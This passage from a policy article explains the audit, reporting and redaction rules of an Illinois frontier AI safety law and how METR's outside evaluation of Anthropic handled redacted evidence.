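According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send the audit material to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

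Carahsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether officials receive the full report or only the redacted public version. If they receive only the public version, they must rely on the company's judgment about what to remove, unless they can obtain the rest another way.

Illinois also exempts certain information connected with the law from public records requests, so a journalist might not be able to obtain what a company sends to the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's annual report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

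A bad audit can still have consequences. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. But the law does not let private citizens sue, and lawsuits were one of the consequences in NTIA's accountability chain. Customers could still act on the findings. DLA Piper (2026) said public audit reports might affect companies that sell or use tools built on the audited models, but that it was too early to tell.

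A federal audit requirement could eventually replace the Illinois one. The state must identify federal audit rules that are at least as strict as its own, and the process can allow compliance with those rules to count in Illinois. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it requires nothing.

There is no good evidence that the Illinois audit requirement came from NTIA. Davis Wright Tremaine traced the law's basic design to California and New York, and DLA Piper noted that legislators, researchers and advocates had long debated outside audits.

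### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, but Anthropic has already opened its records to outside evaluators and controlled what they published. In October 2026, it gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted public accountability but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It instead let evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

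*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by the nonprofit METR on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on it. These terms are better for readers than a nondisclosure agreement that hides the existence of a finding. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

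Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous, or a commercial one, since those developers are Anthropic's competitors. An outsider cannot judge how much each reason mattered without seeing the redacted evidence.

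METR was able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the review, readers of Anthropic's public risk report would not have had a second opinion from someone who had also seen the private version.

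Outside readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot check it.
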